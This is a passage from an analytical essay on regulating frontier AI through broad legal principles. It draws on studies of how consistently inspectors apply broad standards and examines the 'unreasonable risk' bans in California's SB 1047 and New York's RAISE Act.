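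It also shows that a shared reading would not fix low penalties or weak detection. If the penalty in the first row were 30, a purely calculating developer would spend nothing even if it knew exactly what the standard required. The same would happen if the penalty stayed at 60 but the enforcer noticed only half of all breaches. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so even a perfect understanding of the law might not give such a developer much reason to obey it.

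In the model, a lenient enforcer might promise to accept any reading that a reasonable developer could hold. The developer would then spend the least that any such reading requires. That is 30 if the readings range from 30 to 50, which may be tolerable, but nothing if they range from 0 to 80. Predictable leniency can therefore replace a shared reading only where people's readings are already fairly close.

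### Caution, smaller promises and requests for rules

The law professor Steven Schwarcz called this cautious response the "principles paradox". A principle is supposed to leave firms free to choose how to comply, but firms that do not know how an enforcer will read it may act as cautiously as they would under detailed rules. Black reports that Schwarcz's examples involve common-law courts. She expects the problem to be at least as bad with regulators, whose reasoning lawyers find harder to anticipate.

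Black adds that firms may become more alike because they buy similar compliance systems from the same consultants. She had only anecdotes about financial institutions racing to acquire the latest systems, and no detailed research existed yet. If she is right, similar conduct across an industry is poor evidence of a shared reading, since it may result from firms using the same consultants.

If safeguards are meant to prevent mass deaths, the public might be happy for a developer to spend 50 on them where 40 would do. But over-compliance can mean withholding a useful model from medical researchers. And a legislature that relies on uncertainty to make developers careful could make the standard so uncertain that they stop trying to comply.

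Firms can also respond by promising less, a possibility the argument leaves out. Black cites a case in which the Financial Services Authority penalised Deutsche Bank for breaching rules that did not apply to it, because the bank had adopted an internal policy of following them. She warns that such penalties could discourage firms from aiming for higher standards. SB 53 deliberately makes a developer's own framework enforceable, which creates a similar incentive. A developer that is unsure how the Attorney General will interpret "robust" can leave the word out of its framework.

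The demand for detailed rules is easier to explain. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised companies sensibly lobby for clarity, and that they will accept a less favourable rule if it is clear. In the example above, a clear requirement of 45 is stricter than the average of the range from 30 to 50, but it costs the developer 45 instead of 50. With a range of 0 to 80, the developer would prefer any clear requirement below 60.

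Not every firm will want rules, though. According to their 2017 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the effect of uncertainty depends on its source and on how enforcement works. Uncertainty hurts firms when enforcement is "targeted", meaning that a larger departure from the law makes enforcement more likely.

Economic theory is ambiguous about which response is most common, but *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, which supports the case for a shared reading. It also argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that advisers will help to build that reading.

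### Does a principle have to fail or become a rule?

Black makes a narrower claim than the last premise. She says that if a regulator punishes every infraction, firms will demand clear boundaries and principles-based regulation will turn into a regime of detailed requirements. But a regulator that rarely enforces a principle will lose credibility. Whether principles-based regulation survives therefore depends on how it is enforced as well as on whether people share a reading of the principles.

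Guidance can turn principles into rules. Black found that most firms treated the Financial Services Authority's guidance as binding, although the Authority said it was not. Enough guidance amounts to making rules "by the back door", without the public consultation and cost-benefit analysis that formal rules required.

Montana's speed limit is an example of a principle that failed outright. For several years the state told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and prudent". The Montana Supreme Court then held that this was too vague to satisfy the state constitution's guarantee of due process, and Montana repealed the standard in 1999. Ford, who recounts the episode, warns that driving is not really analogous to securities trading. It is not very analogous to frontier AI either, because it is feasible for a regulator to discuss a standard with a handful of large developers but not with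 all of a state's drivers.

Ford's explanation of the financial crisis involves a different failure. She argues that regulators did not take part actively and sceptically in deciding what the principles meant, so supervised self-regulation slid into plain self-regulation. Firms in such a system could still share a reading of the principles, but they would have formed it without active, sceptical regulators.

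Regulators who have seen the same problem 50 times may know enough to write a sensible rule about it, so a new rule does not always mean that the principle has failed. Black recommends detailed rules as "fixed points" where firms most need them and principles for everything else. Such a regime needs less shared understanding than one that relies on principles alone, because people have to agree on how to interpret the principles only where no detailed rule applies.

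### Courts can supply the meaning later

Kaplow (1992) poses a more serious challenge in *Rules Versus Standards*, which distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. On this view, lawmakers who adopt a vague standard are postponing some work, which may save money, rather than writing a defective law.

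Suppose it costs $1 million to work out the right precautions for one kind of conduct. A legislature writing rules for 50 kinds would have to spend $50 million in advance. If only two of them ever led to a dispute, courts applying a standard could work out the precautions for those two for $2 million. But if 1,000 firms did the same thing every day, a rule would be cheaper, because the legislature could work out the precautions once instead of each firm having to do so for itself. Standards are therefore cheaper where conduct is rare and varied. Frontier AI seems to fit, since it has few developers and its models change rapidly.

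A defender of this view can go further and argue that firms and courts don't need to have dealt with each other before. If they all take "reasonable" safeguards to be those that prevent more harm than they cost, a developer and a judge with the same evidence could do the calculation separately and reach the same answer. The developer would need good engineers and economists to do this.

This is a good reason to doubt that a shared reading must come from years of conversation. The example still depends on a shared reading, though, because the developer and the judge already agree on what "reasonable" means. They also need similar evidence. If one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100, the same test could produce opposite results.

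Leaving courts to interpret principles is also less attractive for catastrophic risks. A court might not decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate until more than 50 people had died. Rarer conduct makes a standard easier to adopt, but it also leads to fewer rulings for other developers to learn from, so the standard stays vague for longer.

### Citigroup's bond trades

The Financial Services Authority used two principles to fine Citigroup for trades that no rule covered and nobody had foreseen. Black adds that the traders' program placed orders for more bonds than existed, and that the trades disrupted several markets for days and angered European governments. The case seems to show that a principle can work without a shared reading of the relevant conduct. If regulators can punish conduct nobody had thought about, it is hard to see why they should wait until everyone agrees on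 how to classify it.

Whether the market shared a reading of the principles depends on what counts as sharing one. Nobody had a view about this particular strategy, but most people in the market may have agreed that a bank should think carefully before overwhelming several exchanges at once. The two principles concerned due care and responsible organisation, so the Authority did not have to show that the trades were forbidden in themselves. To establish whether a shared reading existed, we would need to know what other banks would have said if someone had described the plan to them the day before. If nearly all of them would have called it careless, then a shared reading existed and extended to something new.

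The case does show that a regulator can punish a firm under a principle, but the principles did not guide the traders, since they went ahead. The fine may have guided other banks afterwards. If so, the Authority helped create a shared reading by enforcing the principle.

### Can principles create the community?

The most damaging objection to the argument is that people can't share a reading of a norm until the norm exists. The advisers on London's junior market learned what "appropriate" governance meant by applying the word to one company after another. If legislatures had to wait for an interpretive community before adopting a principle, they might never adopt one. Jonas Schuett and co-authors have proposed starting with principles for frontier AI.

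The Financial Services Authority deliberately tried to build a shared reading of its principle on treating customers fairly. Black describes how the authority turned one sentence into six desired outcomes, such as giving customers clear information before and after a sale, and told firms to start implementing their programmes by the end of March 2007. It also examined firms' product design, which regulators had mostly left alone, and published examples of good and poor practice, all without introducing any new rules.

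It is unclear how well this worked. Black wrote while the programme was still under way and did not yet know whether it would reduce mis-selling. She also found that the Authority's many speeches and papers made firms worry that they had missed something. The programme is better evidence that close supervision can build a shared reading than that a principle can do so alone.

Black argues that trust is similarly circular, because principles can help create trust between firms and regulators, but the system will not work unless some trust already exists. The same may be true of shared readings. Students can learn what makes an essay "good" from a teacher's marks and comments, but only because they already know roughly what an essay is for.

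### Two meanings of "precondition"

The argument is unconvincing in its strong form, which requires a shared reading to exist before a legislature adopts a principle. The advisers on the junior market built much of their shared reading by applying principles that already existed, and Kaplow shows why lawmakers might reasonably leave a standard's content to adjudicators.

A weaker version of the argument is that a principle reliably guides conduct only to the extent that firms and enforcers share a reading of it by the time the firms have to act. The objection about order does not affect this version, which applies whether the principle or the community came first. The Citigroup case does not refute it either, because it concerns how firms behave beforehand, not whether a regulator can punish them later. It is also compatible with Kaplow's argument, since a developer that can work out what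 a court will decide already shares the court's reading, even without any contact between them.

Predictable leniency is an exception. Firms can act with some confidence under an uncertain principle if they know the regulator will forgive reasonable mistakes. But a purely calculating firm will then aim for the least demanding reading it can defend, so the public gets less protection than the principle was meant to provide.

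Even the weaker version is hard for frontier AI laws to meet, because it matters how long a shared reading takes to form and what happens in the meantime. British regulators could make firms review years of pension sales, but no regulator can provide a similar remedy for people killed by a pathogen that a model helped someone make. The weaker version also assumes that people who work with broad standards come to apply them alike, which researchers can check by giving several inspectors the same case.

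## Whether inspectors apply broad standards alike

In 1987 the Australian government started to judge nursing homes by 31 broad standards, including that a home should have a "homelike environment" and that staff should respect residents' dignity. American regulators had hundreds of specific rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, concluded that Australian inspectors agreed with one another much more than American ones did. The two researchers had expected inspectors to disagree constantly about the Australian standards, and had been embarrassed to describe them to American regulators.

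Ratings are reliable if different assessors give the same case the same rating, and valid if that rating is right. A ruler marked as 12 inches that is really 13 inches long is reliable but not valid, because it gives the same wrong measurement every time.

### The Australian study

Braithwaite and Braithwaite sought to study 50 nursing homes in New South Wales and Victoria, and only one refused. In each home, a government team of two or three inspectors made its normal visit, which took 6.5 hours on average. An independent rater, a senior nurse, inspected the home at the same time, and the rater and the team were not to discuss the standards with each other. Afterwards, the team and the rater each rated every standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

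The researchers then added up each home's ratings. The reliability of these totals was 0.93 (where 1 is perfect consistency) before the two sides saw each other's ratings and 0.96 after they conferred. On the "homelike environment" standard, the two sides gave the same rating in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% after.

A rater and a team can give a home the same total score even if the rater marked it down for its food and the team for privacy. Agreement on each standard is therefore better evidence that they read the standards the same way, and it was high for all 31. Their disagreements came from collecting different information about as often as from interpreting the standard differently.

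The argument that principles need a shared reading depends more on agreement between inspectors and firms than on agreement among inspectors. The Australian researchers tested this too, by asking 410 directors of nursing, who ran the homes, to rate their own homes soon after an inspection. The directors gave the same rating as the inspectors 92% of the time on average, and 84% of the time on "homelike environment", the standard with the least agreement. They rated their homes more generously than the inspectors did, but the correlation between the two sets of total scores was 0.88. Some directors may have been influenced by what the inspectors had just told them. But 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and the researchers credit the course with creating a common understanding across the industry.

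The study has several limits. Only one independent rater assessed each home. This probably lowered the agreement, since the lone rater admitted to missing something more often than the teams did. The researchers filled quotas for features such as size and ownership instead of choosing homes at random. Most importantly, they compared inspectors only with others from the same state, and their fieldwork led them to suspect serious inconsistency between states.

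### The American studies

By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards for nursing homes. With state rules added, most inspectors were checking more than a thousand requirements. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three studies in which two teams inspected the same homes under these rules.

| Place | How the teams visited | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | A state team, then a federal team about 30 days later | Both teams cited 8% of all the deficiencies found |
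| Tennessee, 21 homes | Two state teams, a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | A state team and an independent team at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of all the deficiencies found |

The Tennessee figure isn't comparable with the other two. The second team there found twice as many deficiencies as the first. If the first team cited 100 and the second 200, with 25 in common, they cited 275 different deficiencies, and about 9% of these appeared on both teams' lists. On this measure, the overlap was 8% and 9% for teams that visited on different days and 58% for teams that visited together.

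Some of the low overlap may reflect changes in a home between visits rather than differences in how inspectors read the rules, but such changes are unlikely to explain most of it. Homes usually fix problems after an inspection, but the later teams in Wisconsin and Tennessee found more problems than the earlier ones. An internal federal memorandum on the Wisconsin visits concluded that most of the problems found in the second inspection had existed during the first.

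A later study in Kansas had a design closer to the Australian one, with two teams surveying each home together. *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process* (Lee, Gajewski and Thompson, 2006) reports a reliability of 0.87 for the total number of deficiencies, not far below the Australian 0.93. Yet the teams often disagreed about how serious a deficiency was or which regulation the home had breached. The two countries therefore probably differ less than a comparison of 0.93 with 8% suggests, because those figures measure different things.

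### Agreement by chance

Even a high percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two inspectors each pass 90% of homes at random. They will both pass a home 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82% of homes by chance.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

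If the two inspectors actually agree on 90% of homes, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the inspectors achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* reports a very similar real case. Research nurses and the homes' own nurses agreed 89.1% of the time about whether a resident had a urinary tract infection, but only about 8% of residents had one, and kappa was 0.45.

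How impressive the 88% agreement on "homelike environment" is therefore depends on how many homes passed. Kappa would be 0.76 if each side passed half of the homes, but only 0.33 if each passed 90%. Braithwaite and Braithwaite argued that high pass rates did not explain their results. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, and raters agreed with the teams about failures as readily as about passes.

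The American overlap figures have the opposite problem, because they leave out the rules that both teams thought a home had met. Suppose two inspectors check 500 rules and each cites 10 breaches, five of them the same. Together they cite 15 different rules, so their overlap is 33%. But they agree about 490 of the 500 rules, or 98%, and kappa is 0.49, so someone could choose a figure that makes the inspectors look consistent or inconsistent.

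### Why specific rules might produce less agreement

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and they think the number of rules explains much of the difference. American inspectors could not keep a thousand rules in mind and forgot many of them altogether. When they noticed a problem with, say, infection control, they would search for a rule to put it under. Two inspectors who had seen the same problem could cite different rules, or one could cite three rules where the other cited one. The team leader would then tick "met" for everything else, usually without discussion. An Australian team could go through its 31 standards one at a time, list the evidence for and against each, and collect more if needed.

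Specific rules also tempt inspectors to make exceptions. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which was against the rules. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either of them would have been upsetting, so he ignored the breach. But he warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it.

Australian inspectors also had the advantage of knowing whose opinion to consult. Two teams that may never agree on what good food is can still agree on whether the residents like it. If two homes served identical food but only one home's residents liked it, giving the homes different ratings would be consistent.

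These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies changed only the breadth of the standards. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated Australia's standards, and nearly all the directors had taken the course. A thousand specific rules might also have worked better after that much preparation. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", given the small samples and flawed designs.

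A Wisconsin project asked pairs of professionals to judge homes by just 11 criteria. Their reliability was 0.78 in a pilot and slightly better in the final study. However, their judgements barely correlated (0.12) with the number of breaches that government inspectors cited. So American professionals could agree about the quality of a home when they had few criteria, which makes it less likely that incompetence caused the low overlaps.

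The evidence is clearer that specific rules and training don't guarantee agreement. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* describes inspections of public pharmacies in Uganda by experienced inspectors trained on a checklist of 67 measures. The median agreement between inspectors was 71%. Small disagreements could also change the overall verdict. District inspectors certified four facilities that the expert inspector had rejected, each time differing from the expert on only one critical measure.

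### English hospitals

In 2013 and 2014 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, tried a system that relied on expert judgement within broad standards instead of a detailed checklist. Inspectors rated hospital services as outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate in each of five domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership.

Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, sent 10 short descriptions of hospital services to people who had just served on inspection teams. The 286 who completed the exercise chose a domain and a rating for each description. They all had the same information, so any disagreement came from how they interpreted or weighed it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works for many raters.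 They also simulated groups of five by taking a majority vote of individual answers.

| | Individuals | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |

With only 10 descriptions, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the groups' ratings runs from 0.57 to 0.95. Still, inspectors seem to have agreed more about how good a service was than about which domain the evidence belonged to. One inspector pointed out that a lack of translators makes a hospital less safe, while providing them makes it responsive to its patients. The American nursing-home inspectors had a similar difficulty when they looked for a rule to fit a problem they had noticed.

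The figures for ratings also make agreement look better than it would be under a pass-or-fail standard. Alpha can treat a disagreement between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between distant categories, and nearly all the ratings for any description fell into one or two neighbouring categories. In one case 51% of inspectors chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". That is a small disagreement on a four-point scale, but if the legal test is only whether a service is good enough, the inspectors are split almost evenly.

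Inspectors' professions explained little of the variation, and more experienced inspectors sometimes disagreed more. Interviews suggested that people differed over how much weight to give context. One group discussed a department that had had three "never events" (serious errors that should never happen) in six months. One member could not see how anyone could call it good, while another thought its new precautions were the best he had ever seen. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality, not recent improvement, but some inspectors thought this counterproductive and gave credit for improvement anyway.

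### A consensus meeting in the Netherlands

Dutch researchers tried to improve agreement, first by changing the form that inspectors used and then by getting the inspectors to talk to each other. In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 25 nursing-home inspectors to use either the existing form or a revised one. The inspectors rated risks on a four-point scale from "no risk" to "very high risk". The revised form described good practice instead of failings and required inspectors to tick the relevant items. Fifteen inspectors completed the exercise with the existing form and nine with the revised one. Each judged 16 written cases, half about pressure ulcers (bedsores) and half about the professionalism of staff.

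The researchers then invited all the inspectors to a consensus meeting, and 15 attended. For each topic, the inspectors had 30 minutes to arrange four cases in order of risk, and they could move a case only if everyone agreed. Afterwards, they separately judged 16 similar cases using the old form.

| Reliability of one inspector | Old form | Revised form | Old form, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
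| Professionalism of staff | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The form made little difference, while reliability was clearly higher after the meeting. But only the test of the form was randomised. The inspectors who attended the meeting may have been more conscientious than those who did not, and they judged slightly different cases afterwards.

These figures are much lower than the Australian ones, partly because the cases were so alike. The researchers used only cases of "slight" or "high" risk, since Dutch inspectors mostly visit homes that already look risky. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases:

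reliability = case variance / (case variance + inspector variance + error variance).

For professionalism with the old form, reliability is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.08 + 0.39) = 0.47. If the case variance had been four times as large and the inspectors had behaved the same way, reliability would have been 1.64 / 2.11 = 0.78. Inspectors can therefore look reliable when the homes range from excellent to terrible, but unreliable when all the homes are near the borderline.

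The meeting also revealed disagreements that no definition would have settled. Some inspectors refused on principle to give the rating "no risk". Others avoided "very high risk" because they wanted to build up goodwill with an institution. They might have agreed completely about the state of a home but had different ideas about what a rating was for.

A trial in Seattle provides stronger evidence that discussion helps. Researchers randomly assigned half of the area's food inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs one day a week for four months (Ho and Elias 2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). The pairs scored each restaurant separately and then discussed their differences. They cited major items differently in 60% of inspections, even though they saw the same kitchen and agreed on the food risks. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, compared more than 28,000 inspections that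 the two halves of the staff carried out independently. The inspectors who had worked in pairs found 17% to 19% more violations and appeared to vary less, though substantial differences remained. The programme also included written guidance and training on the most troublesome items, so discussion may not explain the whole effect.

### Consistent but wrong

After the Dutch meeting, inspectors judged staff professionalism 0.85 points more strictly on average than a benchmark set by former inspectors. With the old form and no meeting, they had been 0.26 points more lenient than the benchmark. Their ranking of the cases was now closer to the benchmark's, with a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.34, but their average score was further from it. Perhaps the benchmark was too lenient. Even so, an institution that had learned the old standard would have been judged more strictly than it expected under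 the inspectors' new consensus.

Inspectors can also agree because none of them looks very hard. To check whether Australian residents controlled their own money, inspectors asked staff to explain the system, looked at some documents and spoke to residents. Different inspectors reached the same rating this way. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out that if one team had ordered a full audit, it might have uncovered fraud and correctly given a different rating, which would have reduced reliability. American inspectors systematically checked for medication errors and often found error rates of 10% or more. The initial Australian inspections consistently missed such problems.

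Strict instructions can have the same effect. In New York, a protocol required inspectors to use patients' charts to judge whether a bedsore was improving. One inspector also watched the treatment and saw that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators considered this a departure from the protocol and a cause of lower agreement.

A British study of residential care homes raised its reliability from 0.38 to 0.67 by keeping only the items that inspectors rated consistently. Dropping the other items is sensible if they were badly worded, but dangerous if they were hard to rate because they concerned something complicated and important.

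Requirements to produce documents are especially easy to satisfy in form only. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, describe an American nursing home that had to put goals into residents' care plans. One goal was for a resident to smoke in the room on only three days a week. Inspectors could easily have agreed that the plan contained a goal. Similarly, two auditors could agree that a safety framework covers all ten headings in California's law without learning much about whether the developer's safeguards work.

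### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

Across these studies, inspectors agreed most where they had few standards to apply, saw many similar cases, had common training and discussed their judgements. The evidence is strongest for discussion, because a randomised trial in Seattle tested it. The other conditions mostly occurred together in Australia, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

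Frontier AI laws have few standards. California's lists ten headings for a framework, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has a handful of main duties, so an assessor could consider each one properly. But the definition of catastrophic risk also requires assessors to put a danger into the right category. The English results suggest assessors might agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about whether it gives "expert-level assistance" or acts without "meaningful" human oversight.

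Assessors of frontier AI see far fewer similar cases than nursing home inspectors do. Nursing homes all have meals, medicines and bedrooms, and an inspector can visit one after another. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. If these companies all have fairly serious safeguards, assessors will also face the Dutch problem of telling borderline cases apart.

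Assessors of frontier AI have no common training comparable to the Australian course, and the first auditors in Illinois may come from different professions. That mix may not be a serious problem, since inspectors' professions explained little of their disagreement in the English study. But those inspectors were all judging hospitals, which people had long been running and inspecting.

Discussion is the easiest condition to meet, because there are so few developers. But Australian inspectors could also resolve many of their disagreements by asking residents, whereas nobody can tell an AI assessor from experience whether a safeguard is adequate against a catastrophe that has never happened. The assessors would have to discuss forecasts instead, and they could agree on a forecast that is wrong.

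## "Unreasonable risk": what the phrase can mean

The legislatures of California and New York have each passed a bill banning AI developers from releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of mass harm. Neither ban took effect, and neither bill defined the phrase. Supporters of the Californian bill thought it needed no definition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide defending the bill, calls it "an extremely common legal standard" meaning a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. The phrase is common, but that definition is circular, and people have given the same phrase opposite meanings when interpreting older laws.

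### What a reader has to decide

Anyone applying the phrase has to decide whose risk counts. A surgical patient accepts a risk for her own benefit, whereas most people killed by a pathogen would never have used the AI model that helped someone make it. A risk can also be tiny for each resident of a country and still amount to a serious chance of a national disaster.

The size of a risk depends on what the reader compares it with. A new model might look dangerous compared with having no AI models, but harmless compared with a rival's model that has been on sale for a month. It might look more dangerous again compared with a version that has better safeguards.

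Readers also have to decide whether benefits count, as they usually do in American negligence law. Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known version of the negligence test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A very small risk is therefore unreasonable if an easy precaution would remove it, while a much larger one may be reasonable if nobody can reduce it without an excessive burden.

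The phrase also leaves open how likely the harm must be and whose estimate to use. Neither bill gave a number for the likelihood. A developer estimates the danger before release, but a judge may do so after a disaster, and people tend to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened.

### One invented model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer, an auditor and a state's lawyer agree on every fact about a hypothetical new model. If the developer releases it, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use it to cause an event that kills 1,000 people. If the developer withholds it, most of the people who might do this will use models already on the market instead, and the yearly chance of such an event will be 0.95 in 10,000. The model's benefits to the public are worth $500 million a year.

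The developer weighs costs against benefits. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a year. If a life is worth $10 million, somewhat below the figures American agencies use, the expected harm is $1 million a year. The benefits are 500 times larger, so the developer calls the risk reasonable.

The state's lawyer applies a limit under which no model may carry more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event like this. The model's risk is ten times that limit, so the lawyer calls it unreasonable, whatever the benefits.

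The auditor asks how much risk the model adds to that from models already available, and allows an increase of up to 10%. This model raises the risk from 0.95 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, an increase of about 5%, so the auditor calls the risk reasonable.

| Reading | Calculation | Verdict | Verdict if no similar model exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs against benefits | $1 million of expected harm, $500 million of benefit | Reasonable | Reasonable |
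| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 is ten times too high | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |
| Added risk of up to 10% | About 5% more than without the model | Reasonable | Unreasonable |

More testing would not help these three people, because they already agree about what the model can do.

Each reading also requires further choices. Suppose a filter costing $100,000 a year would halve the danger. It would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, a benefit valued at $500,000, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test. But someone who compares only the model's total benefits with its total risk would pass the model with or without the filter.

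A ceiling might apply to the event or to each person. If 0.1 deaths a year are spread evenly over 340 million Americans, each person's annual risk is 1 in 3.4 billion, far below 1 in 100,000. If the ceiling applies to each model separately, ten models that just meet it have a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000, which the lawyer rejected.

The added-risk reading has a similar weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The auditor would approve ten successive releases that each added 10% to the risk, even though together they would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level.

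### California's Senate Bill 1047

Early in 2024, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) contained a stricter test, which did not take a model's benefits into account. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable certain disasters that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model.

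The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties" and included a general category for other harms of comparable severity.

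The text partly defined the comparison by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. The baseline therefore included textbooks and search engines but not a rival's largest model. The auditor in the invented example could not have used this exclusion. But the unsigned guide, which describes a slightly earlier draft, predicted that judges would ask whether a malicious person could have caused the harm anyway, and a developer might have used that question to bring its rivals' models back into the argument.

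The bill also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken "reasonable care":

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other developers would have given a company something concrete to check, and it was sensible not to make it conclusive because a whole industry can be careless at once. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

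It is less clear that these considerations governed the ban. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the bill's standard as reasonable care, the common-law default, and said that no one would have to prove anything or fully prevent harm. That description fits the duties about safeguards, but the clause banning release did not mention care. A developer could have taken every reasonable precaution, found that its model still gave dangerous help with weapons, and remained subject to the ban. Whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable" would have depended on choices the bill left open, including whether to count the model's benefits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

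### New York's one-sentence ban

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned deploying a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from one of the four kinds of weapon or from a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. The bill gave readers even less guidance, since it had no list of considerations like California's and no exclusion for public information. A first violation could have cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

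Professional readers disagreed about who decides whether a risk is unreasonable. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* says the ban covers a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk, which gives the developer the final say. Those words are not in the bill, and a court could have rejected a developer's honest determination. Gluck put the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which normally means that a defendant is liable however careful it was. This suggests that the developer's judgement might be no defence. Both guides are short, and Gluck may have meant only that the ban was firm, but companies read guides like these to find out what a law requires.

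The causation tests that the amendments later removed made the ban narrower than it looks. When a human misused a model, the harm counted against the developer only if the misuse was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance is not "probable" in the ordinary sense, so a developer could have argued that the ban did not cover rare catastrophes, although lawyers sometimes use the word more loosely.

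The developer must also have been able to reasonably prevent or mitigate the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. Read literally, this requirement could have excused the developer in the worst case, where nobody knew how to reduce a model's dangers. A court might have avoided that result by treating the decision not to release a model as a safety protocol.

An earlier print of the New York State Legislature's bill was closer to the auditor's reading, since it counted harm by a human if the developer's activities made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". That print also protected employees who reported an "unreasonable or substantial risk", which suggests that its drafters did not think the two words meant the same thing. A substantial risk could be reasonable if the benefits were large enough, and a small risk could be unreasonable if it was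 easy to remove. The version that passed contains neither provision.

### Was the ban too vague?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, made the fullest case against the "unreasonable risk" standard in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*. He objected that lawmakers had given developers no criteria for deciding when a risk was unreasonable or which safeguards were appropriate, and would punish them afterwards for guessing wrong. He also argued that a general-purpose model's risks depend on what other people do with it, so at release those risks are "largely speculative, diffuse, and unmeasurable".

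The complaint about criteria is a good one, and the disagreement between Gluck and MultiState supports it. The complaint about measurement proves less than Ebers wants. If nobody can measure these risks, a developer cannot show that its model is safe, and an enforcer cannot show that it is dangerous. The law then has to decide who bears the consequences of not knowing. Ebers offers waiting for clearer evidence as one option, but that leaves the public to bear them.

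IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported a broader objection from the AI Alliance, an industry group. The group argued that developers cannot foresee every harm their products could cause, and warned that they would probably not offer advanced models in New York. But the bill covered only a few kinds of disaster, and human misuse counted only if it was foreseeable, so developers did not have to foresee every harm. The warning is more plausible, since a cautious firm may well withdraw a product when it cannot tell what the law allows. The ban never took effect, so nobody knows how many firms would have done so.

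In a press release from the New York State Senate, supporters called the bill a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" that people would expect of any company working on a potentially dangerous product. They added that it would leave no one with an incentive to cut corners. The second point is stronger, because a developer whose own tests look alarming may release the model anyway if it expects a competitor to do so, and a ban that binds both could relieve that pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a related argument that putting such a duty in federal law would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

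Common sense works fairly well as a standard for driving because jurors drive and courts have decided many cases about collisions. Courts have no comparable body of cases about models that help people make pathogens. The ban would still have guided a developer whose unprotected model could take an untrained person through every step of making a weapon, but it would have been much less helpful to a developer whose model had serious safeguards and still posed some danger.

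### What replaced the ban

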